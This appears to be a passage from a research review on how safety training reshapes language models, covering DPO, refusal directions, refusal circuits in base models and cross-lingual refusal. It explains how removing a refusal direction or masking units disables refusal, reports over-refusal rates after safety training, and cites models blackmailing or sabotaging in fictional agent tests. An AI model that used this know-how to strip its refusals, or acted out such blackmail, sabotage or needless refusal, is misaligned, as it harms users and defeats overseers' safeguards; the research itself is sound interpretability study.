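DPO cut the average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, and the toxic value vectors were practically unchanged but fired less strongly. Small changes spread over the earlier layers had shifted the model's activity away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. Much of the shift came from neurons that were inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 still has a slightly negative output, so training could shift the model's activity in one direction by moving the neuron's value vector in the opposite direction.

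The researchers then took the seven neurons whose value vectors best matched the classifier and made their keys ten times larger, so that the neurons fired more easily. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, which shows that the model could still produce toxic text. The test is weaker evidence that they had reversed the trained change, since enlarging those keys would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too.

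This is mostly rerouting, because the toxic neurons stay and training changes when they activate. But the neurons that produce the shift also gain a new function, so there is a small element of a new circuit too, which a cosine similarity of 0.99 can't rule out. The task was also easier than refusal, because the model only had to continue a sentence without becoming abusive.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were so small and scattered because preference methods penalize a model for drifting from its original predictions. DPO measures this drift against a frozen copy of the model. They contrast their result with earlier experiments on ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty and produced "wrappers" concentrated in late layers. Their explanation is a conjecture, since they didn't train a version without the penalty to test it.

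Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared several training objectives. They trained small networks on an artificial language in which each input combines an operation with material to perform it on. The operation stands for a word like "design" and the material for a word like "bicycle" or "bomb". Neither part is unsafe alone, so safety depends on the combination. In safety training, the networks learned to output a single "null" token for unsafe inputs and to respond as usual to the rest.

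The study compared three methods: supervised training on the preferred output, DPO, and unlearning, which rewards the preferred output and penalizes the unsafe one. All three made small changes to the MLP weights that mainly affected unsafe inputs, pushing them toward the weights' *null space*. The null space of a weight matrix $W$ is the set of inputs $x$ for which $Wx=0$, so an input near it has almost no effect on later computation. As a result, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, produced activations similar to those of safe inputs and so didn't trigger the change.

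Jain and colleagues also compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions to check the results from the artificial setup. The differences reflect everything Meta did to turn the base models into assistants, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training or of any one safety training method.

The 2024 results favor the view that safety training leaves old abilities in place and adds a modest change that bypasses them. They also suggest that the choice of method matters little, although the artificial task made similarity between methods likely because they all had the same fixed token as their target.

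### The same models trained in three ways

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compared three training methods on each of three larger models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) and found clear differences between the methods. Supervised training used model answers to 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Reasoning-augmented training added a written explanation of why a request was safe or harmful before each answer. The third method, ORPO, is a relative of DPO that adds a preference term to the supervised loss and needs no frozen copy of the model.

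The table shows the percentage of 2,000 jailbreak prompts that produced a harmful answer, and the percentage of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama, harmful | Llama, over-refusal | Gemma, harmful | Gemma, over-refusal | Qwen, harmful | Qwen, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 6.0 | 59.1 | 0.4 | 51.2 | 17.2 |
| Supervised | 47.8 | 59.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 62.4 |
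| With reasoning | 45.3 | 42.8 | 38.6 | 0.8 | 36.6 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 | 34.4 | 3.4 | 31.6 | 18.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave by far the best protection against jailbreaks. Adding reasoning helped less against jailbreaks, but it greatly reduced needless refusals and nearly eliminated them in Gemma.

To see how the models computed refusal, the researchers first estimated a *refusal direction* at each layer. This is the average activity on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Every method produced a direction that differed from the starting model's and from those of the other methods. In all three models, the directions from supervised training and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the one from reasoning-augmented training.

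They then swapped activity between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time, and measured the effect on the model's preference for a refusal over a compliant answer. In Llama after supervised training, the component with the largest effect was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal, with a score of −0.33. After reasoning-augmented training, it was the MLP block in layer 31, which favored refusal with a score of 0.90. ORPO spread the effect over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, supervised training and ORPO both produced many components of similar importance, while reasoning-augmented training left a few MLP blocks dominant, some favoring refusal and some opposing it. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under all three methods.

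This is good evidence that the kind of safety training affects which components matter for refusal. It has several weaknesses as a controlled comparison, though:

- The ORPO data differed from the rest. It needed pairs of answers, so the researchers drew them from the original safety dataset and ended up with 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000.
- Qwen3 8B may not be a true base model. The study describes it as one, but also as a reasoning model with a thinking mode that the researchers could switch on and off, which suggests earlier post-training.
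- Gemma's rankings were unstable. When the researchers resampled the test prompts, the new ranking of components had an average correlation of only 0.45 with the original after supervised training and 0.39 after ORPO, compared with 0.93 after training with reasoning.
- There is no reported baseline for two training runs with the same method, so some of the contrast between methods may be noise.

The format of the answers may also explain part of the result. After reasoning-augmented training, Gemma and Qwen wrote an explanation before answering, so at the end of the prompt they were about to start explaining rather than refusing or complying. A refusal direction measured there could look different simply because the refusal comes later. The researchers removed the explanation when they classified answers, but that doesn't make the internal computations comparable.

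The study also doesn't show that any method built a new circuit. It compares refusal circuits only among the trained models, and for the starting models it analyzes only the refusal direction. One steering experiment fits the idea that models keep their old understanding and learn a new response to it. In Gemma trained with reasoning, adding the refusal direction in the middle layers, where harmful and harmless prompts differed most, cut successful jailbreaks from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it in the later layers that had the largest effect on the answer cut them only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Strengthening the signal that a request is harmful apparently prevented more jailbreaks than strengthening the refusal itself.

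Supervised training and ORPO teach similar answers, and they produced similar models despite their different losses. The models diverged more when supervised training used the same loss but taught different answers, with reasoning in one case and without it in the other. What the model learns to write may therefore matter more than the loss. This would also explain why Jain and colleagues found the same mechanism under three different losses.

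Nguyen and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares it with supervised training on the same mathematics data. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 26.0% on a set of mathematics problems before training, 68.4% after supervised training and 77.0% after reinforcement learning. On science questions, however, its score fell from 78.5% to 51.8% after supervised training, but rose from 78.5% to 89.5% after reinforcement learning.

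Using crosscoders, the researchers found that the base and trained models shared most features under both methods. Supervised training quickly added many specialized features and then changed little, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes throughout training. That makes sense if a model eventually has no errors left to correct on a fixed set of answers but keeps making new mistakes when it generates its own. The crosscoder used the penalty that can make shared features look specific to one model, so the number of specialized features is uncertain. Strengthening a small set of features that reinforcement learning had boosted also improved the base model, which suggests that reinforcement learning reuses existing features. The study did not concern safety, but it is further evidence that the training method can matter when the data stays the same.

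### Training on reasons and on documents

Recent work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is further evidence that safety training involves more than refusals. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it acted on its own with access to tools and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

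The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios (30 million tokens) in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers to such scenarios with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well every time, but it more often explained its values and why the tempting option was wrong. With the best version of these answers, the rate fell to about 3%. The loss was the same and the behavior was equally good in both datasets. The result held when the researchers repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset.

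Training on only 3 million tokens of a quite different kind of data gave the same improvement. In this data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude normally rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader alignment assessment than models trained on up to 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the test.

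Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The documents resembled ordinary pretraining text, and the models learned to predict them the same way. Models trained on a large set of documents and stories, then given a little general chat training, had a blackmail rate of 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. Models also learned the content of the constitution better from the documents than from conversations with the same information.

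This last method differs from continued pretraining only in scale. It has the same training objective as adapting a model to Basque, and its purpose is partly to teach new facts about what Claude is supposed to be like. In the studies of invented people and renamed concepts, learning new facts reorganized the connections that models used for recall. Something similar could happen when a model learns about its own intended character. Kutasov and colleagues measured behavior rather than circuits, and nobody appears to have checked.

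Document training doesn't always have broad effects. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with about 340 million tokens of documents. One copy of a model the size of o4-mini was trained on documents about AIs choosing well in difficult situations, another was trained on documents about AIs choosing badly, and a third received no document training. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, they ranked as expected. On realistic conversations, the first two scored about the same, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, there was no clear difference among the three. On one conversation test, the model trained on bad behavior was better aligned than the one trained on good behavior.

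The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and OpenAI deliberately left out the safety training that might have built on the documents. But the larger experiment had the weaker effect outside its own subject matter. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic also cautioned in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was describing how broadly training affects behavior, not whether it causes structural change.

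### Whether safety training is one kind of thing

Safety training covers several processes, which differ in what they train the model to write, how soon they run out of errors to correct, and whether they keep the model close to its original predictions. The four-step inference leaves out these differences because it treats safety training as a single process and compares its size with that of language adaptation.

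The inference is strongest for preference training and for training on short, repetitive refusals. In both cases, the objective gives a reason, independent of token counts, to expect limited change, because the errors shrink quickly. In DPO, the comparison with a frozen copy of the model also discourages large shifts. The GPT-2 results fit that expectation, though they come from a small model with an easy task.

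This argument is weaker for training that teaches a model to explain its judgments. Explanations vary more than stock refusals, so the model should keep making errors on them for longer, and the one direct comparison suggests that a model trained on them computes refusal differently. Training on constitution documents is continued pretraining for a safety purpose, so the contrast between safety training and adaptation largely disappears. For this kind of training, circuit studies of how models learn new facts are more relevant than circuit studies of refusals.

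Because developers usually combine these methods, a finding about DPO alone can't establish how deeply safety training as a whole has changed a released model. The third step of the argument would be more defensible if we replaced the reference to data volume with the claim that training creates few new mechanisms when the model quickly stops making the errors that training corrects and the base model can already do most of what the training requires. Whether the second condition is true of refusal depends on how base models respond to harmful requests before any safety training.

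## Judging how new the trained behavior is to the base model

If a base model already refuses some harmful requests, safety training can strengthen whatever produces those refusals. We can expect this because training adjusts each connection in proportion to how much a small change to it would alter the output, and connections in a pathway that already works affect the output more than connections in one that barely exists.

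Suppose the signal that a request is harmful reaches the refusal output through two connections in a row, with strengths $a$ and $b$, so that their combined effect is $ab$. A small increase in $a$ changes the output in proportion to $b$, and the reverse. Under a constant push from training,

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a$$

If both connections in a pathway start at strength $s$, both grow as $s\,e^t$. Connections that start at 0.1 reach full strength, 1, at $t=\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. By then, connections in a second pathway that started at 0.001 have reached only 0.01, and their combined effect is 0.0001. If the first pathway now produces reliable refusals, the model makes few errors, so the training signal shrinks and the second pathway stays weak.

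Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows why the amount of data may matter less than the starting point. More examples of the same kind would not strengthen the rival pathway, because the first pathway already handles them. The rival pathway grows only if the data produces errors that the first can't correct. So we should expect reuse whenever the target behavior already exists in weak form, however much data the developer has. Without that weak form, even training on a small dataset may not lead to reuse.

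### A four-step procedure

To find out how new a behavior is, researchers can:

1. Measure how often the base model already shows it, using several prompt formats and including cases where the behavior would be wrong.
2. Test whether prompting alone produces it. If a short instruction is enough, training may only need to make the behavior the default.
3. Look for an internal representation of it, and check that strengthening or removing that representation changes what the base model does.
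4. Train the model and repeat the third step, to see whether the old representation still controls the behavior or training has added something.

### How base models respond to harmful requests

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) measured how often three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refuse requests. On 100 harmful instructions, the base models refused 48% on average and their chat versions refused 90%. They report that both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not just refusing at random.

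These refusals may not have come from ordinary web text. Developers trained Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 after ChatGPT's release, when its refusals had already spread online. Readers of the post also pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, deliberately included instruction data in pretraining. A model released as a base model may therefore already have had some assistant training.

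LLaMA 1 is a better test because its web training data predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, and when Kissane and colleagues steered it toward refusing, it often responded that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to help. They call these replies "incompetent refusals". Such replies are common online, so a model can produce them by imitation without classifying anything as dangerous.

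Prompting alone can greatly change how often a base model refuses. A follow-up test in the discussion below the post used Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public text collection. When the prompt contained only labels for the user and the assistant, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt also had an introduction that described a helpful and polite assistant but didn't mention safety, it refused all of them. Many of these refusals were incompetent too, and the comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, so the model may have started refusing nearly everything.

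Some base models refuse less often than this. Labunets (2026) found in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that the base version of OLMo 2 1B hardly refuses at all, and that a direction controlling refusal appears only once supervised fine-tuning begins. So even for refusal, the simplest safety behavior, how new the trained behavior is depends on the base model.

Models with matching refusal rates can also respond differently to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six variants of a model that differed only in the end of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, they refused harmful requests at similar rates. The rates then diverged under the same preference training, with the variant labeled "safety" refusing most consistently. Some effect of pretraining had survived supervised fine-tuning without showing up in behavior, which is why the procedure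 does more than count refusals.

### The refusal direction before and after training

For the third step, Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each chat model and added it to the activations of the matching base model. The base models then refused more than 88% of harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction from the base models nearly eliminated their refusals. The researchers concluded that chat training had reinforced a mechanism these two models already used. In LLaMA 1, adding the direction caused refusals but removing it did not prevent them, so training may have changed that model's mechanism more.

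Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite test in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by computing the refusal direction in the base model and removing it from the chat model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each chat model refused.

| Chat model | Unchanged | Its own direction removed | Base model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 0 | 87 |
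| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 |

The trained model hardly depended on the base model's direction in Llama and Gemma, but depended on it heavily in Qwen. Du and colleagues count Qwen as further evidence that the direction doesn't carry over, partly because adding the base direction made the chat model refuse only 27% of harmless requests. But Qwen's drop from 85% to 13% looks much more like reuse of the base direction.

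The two studies are more consistent than they seem, even on Gemma. A base model can respond to the chat model's refusal direction even if the chat model doesn't rely on the base model's own refusal direction. Training may have taken a signal that could already cause refusal and made it the main one, which would be a form of rerouting.

The Llama result is weaker evidence of change than it looks in the table. The base model refused 21% of the harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction lowered that only to 17%. A direction that barely controls refusal in the model it came from was unlikely to control it in another. The researchers may have estimated the base model's refusal mechanism poorly because they had so few refusals to work from, or refusal in that model may not depend on a single direction.

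Another comparison in the same study fits the idea that novelty predicts change. Du and colleagues also computed a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Llama's base model already represented this distinction well, and its direction switched the chat model's answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as the chat model's own. On statements about cities, the effects were 0.90 and 0.88, where 1 is a complete switch. The same post-training preserved the direction for a well-developed ability but changed the one for a behavior the base model showed only a fifth of the time. These are only two cases, and they differ in kind, since one is a judgment and the other is a way of responding.

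Part of what training adds may come from the wording of refusals. Labunets argues that when many training refusals start with the same token, they all push the model's activations in a similar direction. The argument uses the *stable rank* of the target tokens, which measures how many directions share the push. If $f_{\max}$ is the fraction of refusals that start with the most common token, the stable rank is

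$$\frac{1}{f_{\max}}$$

The effective number of refusal openings is 1 if every refusal starts the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common. In experiments on OLMo 2 1B, more varied openings made it harder to disable refusal by removing a single direction. The single refusal direction found in a chat model may therefore partly reflect its stock phrases, and there would be no reason to expect the same direction in a base model that never learned those phrases.

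### A search for refusal circuits in base models

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for whole circuits instead of directions. They studied Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and divided the MLP blocks of each model into more than a million units, each one a row of a weight matrix. Every unit got a switch. The researchers froze the weights and trained only the switches, using a loss with three parts:

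$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(M)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}(\overline{M})+\lambda\,\lvert M\rvert$$

The mask $M$ is the set of units switched on, and $\overline{M}$ is the rest. The first term rewards $M$ for producing refusals when $\overline{M}$ is off. The second rewards $\overline{M}$ for complying with harmful requests when $M$ is off. The third penalizes large masks, using a smooth version of the switches so that training can adjust them gradually. The search used 100 harmful prompts, each with one refusal and one harmful answer, and took 50 updates.

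On harmful prompts from a different dataset, the three intact models refused 48.0%, 35.2% and 15.6% of the prompts. All three refused every prompt when only the selected units, less than 1% of those examined, were switched on, and refused none when only those units were switched off. Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already contain weak refusal circuits.

Three details make this result less striking. All the attention heads stayed on, so the selected units did not act alone. The study reports no test of the isolated units on harmless prompts, and a network that answered every prompt with an apology would also have scored 100%. The appendix lists the Mistral model as the instruction-tuned version, so only Llama and Qwen provide clear evidence about base models.

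A second test used another set of harmful prompts. The researchers removed either the selected units or, as a control, the same number of random units from each weight matrix. The table shows the percentage of prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Intact | Selected units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4 | 91.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.7 | 88.7 | 64.2 |
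| Mistral 7B | 42.1 | 88.1 | 35.2 |

Yu and colleagues then extracted a circuit from Llama at each of 20 checkpoints during safety fine-tuning, starting each search from the previous circuit. The Jaccard overlap between successive circuits fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the overlap between the base model's circuit and later ones was about 0.60. When they ran several independent searches on a single checkpoint, the circuits overlapped by only 0.26.

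By the overlap calculation given earlier, two random circuits that each contain 0.74% of the units would score about 0.004. The observed score of 0.26 is about 70 times that, and means that each circuit shares roughly 41% of its units with another. So the searches repeatedly found some of the same units. But those units may have little to do with refusal in particular, since any circuit that produces grammatical English needs units that handle language in general, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

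The searches that scored 0.78 began with the old answer, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.26 doesn't show that training preserved the circuit. The fall from 0.98 to 0.78 doesn't prove that training changed the circuit either, because the researchers don't report how far a search drifts when it restarts repeatedly on unchanged weights.

### Whether the mask finds a circuit or builds one

The main objection to this method is that optimizing a mask is itself a form of training. The researchers optimized the switches to produce refusals, so they may have assembled a circuit from the model's parts rather than found one the base model uses.

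Masks can build new abilities. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) introduced "supermasks", which are trained to select which of a network's weights to keep while the weights themselves stay at their random starting values. It showed that a supermask can make such a network recognize images. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports masked random networks that match fully trained ones, and *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) used different masks on the same random weights to handle thousands of tasks. Nobody would say that a random network already contained an image recognition circuit in any useful sense.

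The refusal masks are also large enough to encode instructions themselves. Specifying which $k$ of $n$ units are in a mask takes $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ bits. For the 10,376 units selected in Llama, that is more than 80,000 bits, or about 10 kilobytes, far more than it takes to encode a stock apology.

The random-removal control tests whether removing any 1% of the units would break refusal. Random removal did not break refusal in Llama or Mistral, but in Qwen it cut refusals from 61% to 23% and produced more than half of the increase in harmful answers. The control used only one random draw per model, so it's unclear how typical that result is.

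The control can't show whether refusal depended on a distinct circuit before the search. Nobody optimized the random units for anything, while the search rewarded the model for complying once the selected units were removed. A fairer control would train a mask in the same way, on the same number of prompts, to make the model answer harmful requests with something it never normally says, such as a weather report. If an equally small mask succeeded, success at producing refusals would tell us little about refusal in particular. Researchers could also run the search on a base model that rarely refuses, like OLMo 2 1B.

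A circuit's small size also doesn't show that a behavior came from pretraining. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of the method on a Llama chat model that they had trained to refuse any prompt that began with a nonsense phrase. About 100 training examples contained the phrase. Removing 0.42% of the units reduced these refusals from 100% to between 0% and 0.4%. The response to the phrase was certainly new, yet its circuit looked as compact as those in base models.

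Further training gives somewhat better evidence that the selected units matter. In *SafeEvo*, Yu and colleagues ran safety fine-tuning that could change only those units. Over four runs, Llama's harmful answers fell from about 50% to an average of 5.5%. When training could change only an equal number of random units, they fell to 20.3%. Training the selected units clearly worked better, but training random ones still achieved about two-thirds of the improvement, so safety training doesn't seem to need one particular circuit.

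In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that safety has separate mechanisms. In five Llama and Qwen models, they took the directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights most. Later training along those directions was unusually effective, whether it taught mathematics or harmful behavior. They tested directions rather than individual units, so their result doesn't refute the circuit claim, but it suggests that safety overlaps with general learning.

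*SafeEvo* is best read as evidence that some base models contain parts that can produce refusal after a small adjustment. Together with the steering experiments and the base models' own refusals, this is enough to expect that training such models to refuse reuses a good deal of what they already contain. It doesn't establish that the base models already had a complete refusal circuit.

### Not all safety behavior is equally familiar

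Refusing an obviously dangerous request is probably the most familiar behavior that safety training targets. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* argues that this behavior should be easy to add because a model that can carry out a malicious request must already have the relevant knowledge. In the chat version of Llama 3 8B, removing 1.4% of the units raised the rate of harmful answers from 15.5% to 86.5% and reduced general ability much less.

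Applying a particular developer's policy is less familiar to a base model. One company may allow detailed discussion of how malware works and forbid only working code, while another forbids both. A base model may understand every concept in the policy and still be unable to tell from ordinary text what this developer forbids. This resembles the "relevant new knowledge" that Ou and colleagues studied, which extends what a model already represents.

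A model can learn to refuse without learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B supervised safety training, its rate of harmful answers to a mix of direct requests and jailbreaks fell from 65.5% to 34.3%, but it also began refusing most harmless prompts that looked suspicious.

*SafeEvo* shows the opposite failure. After supervised training confined to the selected units, Llama gave harmful answers to only 5.7% of standard harmful prompts, but on harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones, the rate fell only from 64.5% to 62.0%. Unrestricted training lowered the harmful-answer rate on these disguised requests to 50.5%, though the model then refused 18.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% under the restricted method. Strengthening the units behind obvious refusals apparently did little for the disguised requests. However,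 preference training on the same units lowered the rate to 48.5%, so the choice of units doesn't fully explain the result.

Good conduct in a long agent task can be even newer to the base model. Suppose an agent has spent hours repairing a company's software and finds a password that would let it skip a review. It should recognize that nobody authorized it to use the password, find another way to proceed and report the exposed password, even though no one has asked it about ethics. Pretraining text contains plenty of advice about honesty but probably few complete records of an AI system handling such a situation over hundreds of steps.

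Tests of harmful agent requests don't settle how models learn this. *SafeSeek* identified safety units in a Llama chat model using ordinary harmful prompts, then removed them and tested the model on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. Harmful responses rose from 7.9% to 81.5%, so refusing a harmful agent task seems to use much the same mechanism as refusing in conversation. But AgentHarm's requests are harmful from the start, while the agent with the password has a legitimate task and has to notice the problem along the way.

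Not every agent dilemma is new to the base model, either. Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude's misbehavior in fictional agent scenarios by training it to give ethical advice, which makes sense if the model could already recognize the dilemmas and reason about them. It is less clear whether it could do so in long tasks where nothing resembles a familiar moral dilemma.

### How new is a "new" language?

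Languages vary in the same way, and the table places them on the same scale as safety behaviors. The placements are rough judgments and depend on the model.

| Novelty to the base model | Safety behavior | Language | What to expect from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: it appears sometimes, or after a short prompt | Refusing an obviously dangerous request | French, for Olmo 3 7B | Mostly reuse |
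| Partly familiar: the model has many of the ingredients | Applying one developer's policy to borderline requests | Basque, for Llama 2 7B | Reuse, plus some new connections |
| Largely new: the model has seen little that resembles it | Acting well throughout a long, unfamiliar agent task | An invented language with unusual grammar | No safe assumption of reuse |

Most languages that researchers call new belong in the first two rows. Llama 2's pretraining text contained about 2 billion tokens of Japanese, a tiny share of the total, and may have contained up to 100 million tokens of Basque. These amounts are small for pretraining but larger than many fine-tuning datasets. A language with no written record, or one that researchers invented after pretraining, would share general ideas with known languages, but its words and some of its rules would be new to the model.

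Hardly any of the adaptation studies tested a language that was truly absent from pretraining, so they are most informative about extending what a model has already learned. They are a reasonable guide to training a model to refuse obviously dangerous requests if the base model already refuses them sometimes, but a poor guide to training behavior with few precedents in pretraining.

The direct evidence from safety training is skewed the same way. Researchers often study refusal because they can score it from the first few words of a response, but it is also one of the behaviors a base model is most likely to show already. Even if refusal training reuses existing machinery, that result may not carry over to the rest of alignment training, such as learning a detailed policy or good conduct over a long task.

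## Testing the argument in models that have safety training and several languages

Most chat models know several languages and have had safety training, much of it in English. Researchers can therefore study both kinds of learning in the same model. Suppose the middle layers represent a fraud or a bomb in much the same way whatever language the user writes in. Safety training could then attach refusal to that shared concept of harm instead of to English words. If a harmful prompt in language $L$ activates the concept with strength $h_L$, and the connection from the concept to refusal has strength $w$, the refusal signal is

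$$r_L = w\,h_L$$

If this simple picture is right, a refusal direction computed from English prompts should control refusal in other languages, because all the languages use the same connection. Safety training in English should also make the model safer in other languages, because raising $w$ raises every $r_L$. Both effects should be weaker in languages with little pretraining text, where $h_L$ is small. If safety training had only linked English phrases to English apologies, neither the direction nor the training should have much effect in other languages.

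### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested the first prediction in 14 languages, using machine translations of English prompts. For each language, they computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at every layer and several token positions, then kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most on a separate set of prompts. To remove a direction $\hat r$ of length 1 from the activations $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it, at every layer and token:

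$$x' = x-\hat r(\hat r\cdot x)$$

They then gave the models 572 new harmful prompts in each language and used a classifier to decide whether the models complied. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that three chat models complied with before any intervention.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
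| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in all the other languages. Removing a direction taken from German, Chinese or Thai also raised compliance, to close to 90% or higher in all the languages where the models normally refuse. Adding a direction lowered compliance to nearly zero in most languages. In Yoruba, however, adding the English direction to Gemma only lowered compliance from 58% to 28%.

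These results also bear on Labunets's argument that a refusal direction may partly reflect stock phrases. Refusals typically begin with different words in different languages, and Wang and colleagues had to identify those words separately for each language. We would not expect a direction that only produced an English apology to control refusals in German.

If the direction is shared, why do the models comply so much more often in some languages? Wang and colleagues suggest that the models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance to prompts of the same kind and $b$ its average distance to prompts of the other kind. The score is the average of

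$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and a higher value means cleaner separation. In Llama, English scored 0.50 and German 0.22. But Yoruba scored 0.32, although Llama complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. So the score can't explain the differences among languages in that model, even if English does have the clearest separation.

Another of their experiments supports the explanation better. They computed the average difference in the model's activity between harmful prompts it answered and harmful prompts it refused. Adding this difference to the refused prompts made the model answer 20% to 70% of them, and subtracting it from the answered prompts made the model refuse nearly all of them. The answered prompts apparently activated the refusal mechanism too weakly.

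### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts the model complied with in each language after each direction was removed.

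| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The raw figures for Bashkir and Tajik are misleading because the model complied with most prompts in those languages to begin with. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room for an increase each intervention used up:

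$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the compliance rate as a fraction. Removing the English direction gave a $\Delta$ of 0.81 in Bashkir and 0.89 in Tajik, so the few refusals the model produced in these languages depended heavily on it. The Belarusian direction worked well except in Bashkir, where $\Delta$ was 0.13, too small to distinguish from no effect.

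Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably control refusal in any language. The second conclusion fits the result for Bashkir, whose direction had almost no effect on English. It seems too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian. By the same formula, those effects are 0.30 and 0.63.

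The failure of the Bashkir direction is also only weak evidence that Bashkir has a separate refusal mechanism. The model refused only about one in eight harmful Bashkir prompts, so there was little refusal activity to estimate a direction from. The same problem arose with the base version of Llama 3.1. The best layer for Bashkir may also be different, since the English and Belarusian directions came from layer 30, while the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one around layers 35 to 40. The effect of the English direction on Bashkir is more informative, because the researcher could estimate that direction well.

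Adding the English direction supplies the refusal signal directly, however small $h_L$ is in the earlier equation. Compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. This suggests that, besides weak recognition of harm, the steps that turn the signal into a refusal may also work less well in Bashkir and Tajik, though adding more of the direction might have closed the gap.

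This test covered only one model, and the prompts were machine translations. Ivanova reviewed them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, without native proficiency in any of the three languages, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones. The model may not recognize a badly translated request as harmful.

### Shared neurons and language-specific features

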